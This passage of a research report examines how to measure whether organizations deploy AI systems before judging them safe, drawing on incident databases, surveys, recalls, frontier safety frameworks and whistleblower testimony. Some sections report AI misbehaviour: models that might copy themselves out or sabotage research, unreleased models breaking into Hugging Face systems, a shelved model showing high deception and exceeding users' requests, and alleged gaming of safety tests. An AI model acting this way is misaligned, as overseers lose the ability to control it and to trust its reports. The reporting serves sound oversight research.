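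The gap is widest for monitoring. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 6% of leaders said their organizations had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their AI agents. Among hospitals, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their predictive models after launch. EY's standard is stricter, because a hospital that monitors its models but has no way to recover from a failure could count toward the 58% without meeting it. Hospitals have also used predictive models for decades, while most companies acquired agents recently. An agent that can change records is also harder to supervise than a model that produces a risk score for a nurse to read.

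Because of these differences, the hospital results are poor evidence that companies monitor their agents well, and EY's result is poor evidence that organizations neglect AI in general.

None of these academic or government sources gives a rate comparable to TrendAI's finding that one in seven respondents had "extreme" concerns that were overridden. The nearest comparison is between Veterans Affairs, which took four of about 94 deployed high-impact systems (4%) out of use, and EY's finding that 47% of companies using or piloting agents had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. The 4% is a share of systems, not companies, so it doesn't contradict EY's figure.

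Even the 4% is an uncertain measure of missing safeguards, because nobody has established why the department withdrew all four systems. To measure early deployment directly, an inventory would need to include the date and conclusion of each system's safety assessment, and the date the system launched.

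## What incident databases can and cannot show

Incident databases are useful for learning how AI fails. Unlike government inventories, which list AI systems whether or not they have caused trouble, they leave out systems that have run safely for years. They can't be used to measure how often organizations deploy AI systems before judging them safe, partly because of how they collect entries and partly because of a mathematical problem that more entries wouldn't solve.

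### How the collections work

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. When somebody submits a news article or a court filing, an editor checks that it describes a specific event and that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search for the event before they create a new record, so that ten articles about the same crash, for example, count as one incident.

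In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By September 2026, the numbering on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697. The editors have also been adding entries faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incidents for November 2025 to January 2026. The next two roundups gave 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, gives 179 for August to October, which brings the 12-month total to 544.

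New entries rose by two-thirds between the first of those quarters and the last, but harm from AI may not have risen with them. Atherton warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because he noticed manipulated videos in its election and then searched back through the local press. Some new entries also describe old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

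The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has automated the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated events.
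3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among an event's articles becomes the label for the event.
4. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and merges the event with any earlier entry that matches it.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. In November 2026, the monitor's public page, *AIM*, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what each database counts. The monitor's hazards include a German official's forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. Its incidents include a survey about workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. Atherton and McGregor's rules generally exclude forecasts and treat studies of a general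 pattern as "issues" rather than incidents.

Other projects analyze these records or focus on one kind of incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how researchers use language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies, and compares eight models with expert reviewers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the OECD's own entries into 14 themes and tracks how media attention shifts among them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, and rates the evidence as confirmed for 146, strong for 110 and suspected for 33. It cautions that its counts include only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

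### What an entry leaves out

Editors who add an incident to the AI Incident Database fill in its title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties and the systems involved, and can add a note. No field covers what the organization had tested or believed before release. One entry from May 2026 records that Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. Another records that a name-reading system skipped graduates at an Arizona college's commencement. The titles would be the same whether these systems had passed careful tests or gone live over an engineer's objection.

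Many entries have little to do with early deployment. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July, 76 are in Atherton's categories for scams, influence operations, synthetic sexual imagery, and other misuse of synthetic media or people's identities. If a criminal clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her father, the database lists the criminal as the "deployer", and the criminal was not judging whether the tool was safe. The entry is about the fraud, though the company that made the voice-cloning tool may also have released it too early.

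The database's rules also exclude most evidence of caution. Errors that stay inside testing don't normally count, nor do dangerous actions that a built-in safeguard stops. Editors would usually not record a near miss if the invented bank's agent tried to reveal an account number and a filter blocked it, and they would have nothing to record if the bank canceled the agent after a bad test.

Evidence of what an organization knew before release tends to emerge late, through a lawsuit or an official inquiry. The AI Incident Database can attach such documents to the original incident years afterward. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias, the mistake of treating a later verdict as proof that the risk was obvious at the time. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so if a court released a damning memo six months later, the monitor would probably list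 the news as a separate event.

A researcher who read the reports behind each entry to see whether anyone had warned the organization could overestimate how often warnings occurred, because journalists are more likely to mention a warning than the absence of one. Suppose warnings preceded 30 of 100 incidents, and journalists reported 15 of those warnings. For the other 70 incidents, only five had an article mentioning a clean safety review. A researcher who set aside the 80 unclear cases would conclude that warnings preceded 15 of 20 incidents, or 75%, when the true figure was 30%. Using a language model to classify the incidents wouldn't help, because the missing facts aren't in the articles.

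### From 30% of deployments to 72% of entries

Even if researchers correctly labeled every entry in an incident database as an early deployment or a ready one, they couldn't calculate how common early deployment is.

Suppose organizations deploy 1,000 AI systems in a year, 300 of them early. If 6% of the early systems cause an incident and 2% of the other 700 do, the early systems cause 18 incidents and the others cause 14. Early systems then make up 30% of deployments but cause 56% of incidents.

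The press doesn't cover every incident, and an ignored warning makes an incident more newsworthy. If journalists report half of the 18 incidents from early deployments and a quarter of the other 14, the database would contain about 9 entries from early deployments and 3.5 from the rest. Early deployments would then make up 72% of the database, compared with 56% of all incidents.

It is easier to see what happened by using odds. The true odds that a deployment is early are 300 to 700, or 0.43. The difference in incident rates multiplies these odds by three, and the difference in press coverage multiplies them by two:

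odds in the database = true odds × (ratio of incident rates) × (ratio of press coverage)

The result is odds of 2.57 to 1, or 72%. To recover the true share, a researcher would have to divide these odds by both ratios, but the database contains neither, so very different true shares could produce the same 72%.

| Incident rate of early deployments, compared with others | Press coverage of their incidents, compared with others | True share of early deployments |
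|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 72% |
| 3 times as high | 2 times as high | 30% |
| 5 times as high | 4 times as high | 11% |
| 3 times as high | A quarter as high | 77% |

The last row is possible because careful organizations may notice and disclose more of their own incidents. An organization can't report incidents it hasn't detected. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later.

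Collecting ten times as many entries would leave every row of the table unchanged. A random sample of systems that had caused no incident would be much more useful. In the example, 282 of the 968 such systems were early deployments. That is 29%, close to the true 30%, because incidents are rare and leaving out the systems that caused them hardly changes the share.

The same problem affects claims about what causes incidents. Mills reports that, in an IBM study, 92% of AI-related breaches involved organizations without proper access controls for AI. This figure is strong evidence that the controls matter if only 40% of similar organizations that had no such breach lack them, but no evidence if 92% do.

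### An investigation with access to the company

Accident investigators can demand documents and question employees, so they can establish what a company knew. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

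The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The car's only operator was looking at a phone; some months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one.

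The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its weak supervision of operators. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division.

A database entry could have recorded the death, but only someone with access to the company could have learned about the delay before braking or the missing safety plan. These choices came before the crash, so the finding doesn't rely on hindsight. They don't prove that Uber had judged the car unsafe. The company seems to have relied on the operator to prevent accidents without properly assessing whether one person could do so. That is closer to the case of the bank that never tested its agent than to overriding a judgment that the car was unsafe. The car was still in testing, though it put other people on the road at risk.

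In *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, Amir Efrati (2018) reported that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed a warning to Uber executives days before the crash. Miller wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained.

Investigations like this can prove that a company ignored or failed to assess a danger, but they can't show how often companies do this, because officials investigate the worst accidents. A company whose test cars had hit nobody would not have been examined this closely.

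### Recalls of medical devices

A study can avoid this problem by starting with every product on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looked for recalls of all 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized through November 2024. It found 182 recalls, which involved 60 devices.

Because the total number of devices is known, we can calculate that 6% of them had at least one recall. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so counting recalls alone would have made the problem look more widespread than it was. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence from tests on patients or their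 data.

We would expect early recalls of unvalidated devices if some manufacturers released products before testing them properly, but the study doesn't establish that anyone judged these devices unsafe. The FDA had authorized all of them, and it often accepts a device because it is similar to one already on sale, without requiring a clinical trial. A manufacturer could reasonably have taken authorization to mean its device was ready. A recall can also be minor, since the term covers software corrections as well as withdrawals.

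Recall counts also depend on how widely a device is used. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or more hospitals may use them, which gives doctors more chances to find a fault. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many patients each device was used on.

### Three in four businesses, and 544 incidents

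Surveys suggest that public databases miss nearly all AI failures. BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells training and certification, reported in October 2026 that 75% of organizations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats this figure and describes a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. If the 75% comes from that poll and each leader works at a different organization, about 965 organizations had a failure. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 544 incidents worldwide in a year, many of them scams.

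Other surveys have produced both similar and much lower figures. In a survey commissioned by IBM of 3,221 executives at large organizations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Nordqvist notes that the survey did not audit the incidents. In a survey of companies in Germany about AI-related cyberattacks, one in six reported incidents, according to the press release *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (2026). The lower figure is unsurprising because cyberattacks are only one kind of AI problem.

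Different definitions of failure probably explain much of the gap between BSI's survey and the public counts. In the survey, "AI failure" could include a bad summary that an employee corrects in a minute, whereas the AI Incident Database only includes events that caused or nearly caused harm. The same distinction applies to incidents inside AI companies. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. By comparison, Atherton's category for agents and cybersecurity had 11 new entries in three months.

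Secrecy also limits what incident databases can show. Few companies have a reason to tell a journalist that their chatbot gave customers wrong prices, and many don't keep track of such errors themselves. In BSI's *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), only 32% of businesses had a process for logging problems with AI. Mills reports that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents in BSI's 2026 poll, up from 29% the year before, if the questions were comparable.

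These filters shrink the count quickly. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one failure, 10% of the failures do enough harm to qualify, the press reports 5% of those, and the database's editors find half of those stories. The database would then gain two or three entries. One supplier's fault can also affect hundreds of customers and still count as a single incident.

BSI's 75% and the databases' counts can therefore both be accurate. But BSI's figure doesn't measure early deployment any better than the counts do, because well-tested systems fail too.

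### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting makes incident data less dependent on press coverage. In 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The details on its form included the location, speed, injuries and whether the system was on. The form had no field for whether anyone had objected to releasing the software. The order also didn't require companies to report the total distance their vehicles had driven, so the reports alone weren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

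California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to include what the company knew before release.

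The European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which calls for more in a report than California does. A report should describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards, and mention related patterns from monitoring after release, such as near misses. An honest root-cause analysis might reveal that staff knew about a fault before launch, but the code doesn't specifically require developers to say whether they did.

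More countries may make incident reporting mandatory. The OECD's monitor includes an entry on Australia, whose prime minister announced an AI safety regulator in November 2026 after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website. The regulator is to require rapid incident reports.

Regulators could learn much more about early deployment if they also asked on these forms what the last safety assessment before release concluded and whether anyone had already reported the fault. Without those answers, an official has to compare the incident report with whatever the company published at release, such as a system card. Even that will be difficult for the public in California, because the annual summaries the state must publish from 2027 will be anonymized.

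## What frontier AI developers report about their own releases

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish more about their releases than most businesses do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades these companies twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. Some have answered its question about whether outside safety tests of a model finished before or after "broad internal deployment", which FLI defines as many teams in the company having access for normal use. A model can be deployed in this sense before the public can use it.

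Three companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in summer 2025. Five of the eight companies it graded that winter took part, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), five of nine took part: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI, which had answered before, did not respond, nor did DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

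| Survey | OpenAI | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | After | Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) apparently "partial"; apparently no answer from xAI |
| Winter 2025 | After | xAI apparently "before"; Z.ai apparently "partial"; apparently no answer from Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2026 | After | One "before"; apparently no answer from the other three |

"Partial" means that outsiders had finished testing the model for hacking ability, scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness, such as knowing when it is being tested. Only OpenAI's answer is certain in all three rounds.

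OpenAI's "after" means that many of its staff were using a model before outside testers had finished testing it. But OpenAI also runs its own tests, and may have judged the model ready for internal use based on those. Similarly, the invented bank might let clerks use the agent while an outside laboratory was still working through the 10,000 test conversations. The bank would be deploying early only if its rules required the laboratory's result first.

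OpenAI's rules for internal use were still developing. In the winter 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. By summer 2026, OpenAI wrote that internal deployment is itself a risk once a model is good enough at hacking, because the model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. FLI advises OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

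An answer of "before" isn't necessarily more reassuring. xAI apparently gave that answer and, in the same survey, seems to have reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. If so, its outside tests came before deployment, but no rule required anyone to act on a bad result.

FLI campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of its 37 grading indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement that FLI organized against developing superintelligence. FLI's stake in the subject affects its grades more than it affects the companies' answers. OpenAI knew that its answers would feed into a public grade, so it had little reason to report "after" unless it was true.

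The 2026 results also seem to contain a printing mistake. The survey asked whether the version each company released was the one that had gone through the final safety tests. OpenAI's printed answer appears to be about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and is identical to Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had modified the model and described all the changes, but added that the changes were very minor and that its summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. A year earlier, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it tested an earlier version of its model and then repeated the automated tests on the final one.

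### Days instead of weeks

Press reports describe a different problem, that testers had too little time before a public release. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests.

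The Financial Times published a similar account in April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. According to EA Crux Project's wiki *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the article reported that testers got "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The wiki puts the cut at more than 95% by comparing less than a week for o3 with over six months for GPT-4. This overstates the cut in testing time, because OpenAI has said it spent the six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it.

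Automation could in principle make up for lost time. Suppose that testers take an average of three weeks to find a certain dangerous behavior, with the same chance of finding it each day. Their chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/21),

or 93% in eight weeks but only 21% in five days. If automation makes them three times as fast, the chance in five days rises to 51%. They would have to work about 11 times as fast to match the eight-week test. Automation also helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for.

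Complaints about short tests continued in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers reported having days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Two companies, however, told FLI that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was more than two weeks. Both accounts can be true, because FLI asked about the longest access and the testers who complained may have had less time.

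A short test does not prove that a company deployed a system before judging it safe. If OpenAI's staff finished every test their rules required and judged GPT-4o safe, then the judgment came before deployment, though it may have been poorly supported. If they had planned the launch so that a negative result was not a real possibility, the judgment was a formality. The launch party is some evidence that it was a formality, but companies also plan parties for launches that may still be delayed.

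### How a test result becomes a decision

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The policies broadly work as follows:

1. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as hacking, and defines a threshold for it.
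2. Staff test the model at set times, and try to bring out its full ability so that they don't underestimate it.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to put particular safeguards in place before deploying it. Without them, it must halt deployment, and in some cases development too.
4. Internal and outside oversight is supposed to check that the company follows the policy.

A framework defines "ready" in advance, but not every developer has fully implemented one. In FLI's 2026 survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai had not published a framework.

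OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence under the company's framework. FLI recommends removing that power. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. If OpenAI's leaders released a model against the group's advice, that would be an override and perhaps also a risk acceptance, but outsiders wouldn't know unless they saw the advice.

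A company can also change the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach their red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

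Suppose the bank's agent leaks data in 3 of 10,000 test conversations, and the bank raises its limit from 1 to 5 the week before launch. Its records will show that it judged the agent safe enough to launch, but raising the limit didn't make the agent any safer. There can be good reasons to change a standard, for example if better monitoring makes each leak less harmful. An outsider can check whether the standard changed by comparing the rules from before and after the test result, if the company publishes both.

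### A released model and a shelved one

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI publicly applied its framework to an upcoming model called Astra, announcing that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, it paused some of its work on models. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in contrast, insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

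On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model.

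OpenAI released a model rated "Critical", a term that describes what the model can do. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI judged beforehand that they were. A headline that mentioned only the rating could make the release sound like an admission of early deployment.

The August pause is good evidence that the framework also affected decisions inside the company. In 2025, OpenAI told FLI that a model that was forecast to reach the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the public could use it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own work before it was sure that Astra had reached that level.

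OpenAI had an urgent reason to be careful, because in July its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was not involved, but that an unnamed, unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a safety judgment made just before public release comes too late for some risks.

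On September 28, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

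The GPT-6.1 decision is strong evidence that a negative safety judgment can stop a release. The decision was about a specific model with obvious commercial value, the company gave safety as the reason, and the objection came before the launch.

In July 2025 OpenAI also postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, because it wanted to run more safety tests and could not take the model back once people had copies. The OECD lists this delay in its monitor of incidents and hazards, under the title *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), because the model could plausibly lead to harm. A researcher who treated every entry in the monitor as a sign of carelessness would therefore miscount a delay made for safety reasons.

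These cases don't show how often OpenAI stops a release. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported the decision, which OpenAI then confirmed. Other models may have failed without anyone outside the company hearing of it. In FLI's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the level of risk that bars release and stays unreleased. The decision on Astra also concerned public release, so it doesn't show how widely OpenAI's own staff had already used the model.

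The announcement also came at a convenient time for OpenAI, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure to show that they were accountable. That is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's general statements about caution, such as the claim in its November *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It is a weaker reason to doubt the GPT-6.1 decision, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

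EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. FLI stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 survey on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's answer of "after" may describe a practice it has since changed.

### Doubts in system cards

System cards sometimes show how uncertain a release decision was. One example is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Anthropic's framework called for stronger safeguards if the model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement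 for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic made this readiness judgment before release and published its basis, but the evidence was thin. Even with a random sample of 16 staff, there would be a 5% chance of getting no "yes" answers if 17% of all staff believed the model could do it. The 16 may also share blind spots, and they work for a company that wanted to release the model. However, they had used the model for real research, which is more than most outside testers can do in a few days. FLI recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, but in this case the quantitative tests had stopped being useful.

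Developers sometimes publish more damaging information after a release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has admitted going ahead despite its testers' doubts. However, the doubts were vague, and it is debatable whether they amount to a safety objection.

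OpenAI told FLI that it has the final say over the text of its system cards, including what it prints from outside testers' reports, and that testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. METR has published a report on such tests and stated that OpenAI's redactions did not change the report's conclusions. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers nevertheless have to stay on good terms with a company because the company gives them access voluntarily.

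In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but it found Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal objections that a system card leaves out. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*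 (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's testimony deserves particular weight because he worked on the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's releases. Both men also gave up well-paid jobs, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating for personal gain. But they were judging the company's culture rather than describing a specific release. To show that a company overrode a safety objection, a former employee would have to identify the model, the objection, and the person who decided to go ahead.

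Earlier testimony has the same limitation. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed company. Another source, with direct knowledge of one company's practices, believed that the company was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them. If so, the company could have recorded an unsafe model as safe. But the accusation came from one anonymous person, and readers can't check it.

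Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 2026, including 267 anonymous ones, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Coxon signed while still at Anthropic.

The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so they were not simply employees protesting against their bosses. Saachi Jain also signed, two months before announcing the GPT-6.1 decision. Other signatories, including a recruiter and an account executive, may never have taken part in a release decision. Someone who signs a statement about the whole industry may also be satisfied with every release by their own employer.

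The rate of early deployment is a share of releases, so it can't be calculated from the number of people who resigned or signed. Suppose one company overrides an objection to one of its 20 releases, and 50 employees hear about it and ten resign. Another company overrides objections to five of its 20 releases, but only the objecting engineer and her manager know about each one, and nobody resigns. The first company would look worse in the newspapers, although its rate is 5% and the second company's is 25%.

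The number of signatories depends on how organizers spread the word and how safe employees feel about signing. A company with many signatories may have more worried staff, or its worried staff may just be freer to speak. Nearly a quarter of signatories were anonymous, possibly because they feared their employers or wanted to avoid publicity.

### Undisclosed tests and missing tests

Most of the agents that businesses use don't come with a detailed system card. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

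These figures count missing disclosures. If the developers of 20 of the 25 agents had tested them privately, only five of the 30 agents (17%) would have gone into use without an internal safety test. The share would be 83% if none of the 25 had been tested. Like the blanks in the US government's inventory, the index doesn't show whether tests were skipped or just not reported. Some developers build their agents on another company's model and may rely on that company's tests.

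When a safety test goes unreported, asking the company directly can show whether the company ran it. FLI asked companies whether they had trained their latest model to excel at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents, to find out how harmful someone misusing the model could make it. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5. It said outsiders can't retrain a model whose files it keeps to itself, so it had instead tested a version without the usual refusals. It had run the retraining test on its downloadable models.

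FLI's survey also has missing answers. In both rounds it took part in, Anthropic apparently did not answer whether outside tests come before or after internal deployment. A missing answer does not mean "after", and counting it that way would penalize Anthropic for taking part, because companies that never returned the survey have no blank answers to count.

### Outside auditors

Auditors with access to internal records could answer questions that surveys and system cards leave unanswered. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

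The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can replace an auditor it hires, so auditors may have the same reason as outside testers to stay on good terms with the company. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but laws and professional rules limit it.

An audit that only checks whether a company has a safety team and a written policy would measure its governance gap, and it would add little because most of these companies already publish a policy. To find early deployments, an auditor would need a list of every model the company put into use, including those used only by its own staff. The list would need to include each model's launch date, the date and conclusion of its safety assessment, and any unresolved objections.

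With such a list, an auditor could report, for example, that a company deployed 40 models in a year: 36 after a positive judgment, three before any judgment and one despite an unresolved objection. The rate of early deployment would be 10% if the company's rules required that objection to be settled before release. The auditor could publish the four counts without revealing anything about how the models work.

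## Whether pressure causes early deployment

Surveys and news reports usually attribute early deployment to pressure from competitors, chief executives or deadlines. That explanation contains three claims: that people feel pressure to deploy AI, that pressure and early deployment occur together, and that easing the pressure would make early deployment less common. A company deciding whether to relax its deadlines needs to know whether the third claim is true.

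### Feeling pressure and acting on it

Most of the surveys, including the TrendAI survey that reported the 67% figure, support only the claim that people feel pressure. To find out whether pressure and early deployment occur together, a researcher would have to ask about both and compare organizations that were under pressure with those that weren't.

EY asked about governance that people had bypassed to meet a deadline, so a "yes" includes the respondent's opinion of why it happened. In academic interviews, many practitioners also blamed short deadlines, and they may well be right. But a manager who skipped a safety review might rather blame the deadline than admit that she thought the review was pointless, and she might have skipped it even with more time.

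Even a strong association between pressure and early deployment wouldn't show that pressure causes it. Suppose banks launch 100 AI systems under tight deadlines and another 100 without them. Some are agents and some are simple tools, such as a search box for the bank's website. Agents are harder to test, so banks launch 40% of them early, compared with 5% of the simple tools, with or without a tight deadline.

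| | Tight deadline | No tight deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 80 launches, 32 early | 20 launches, 8 early |
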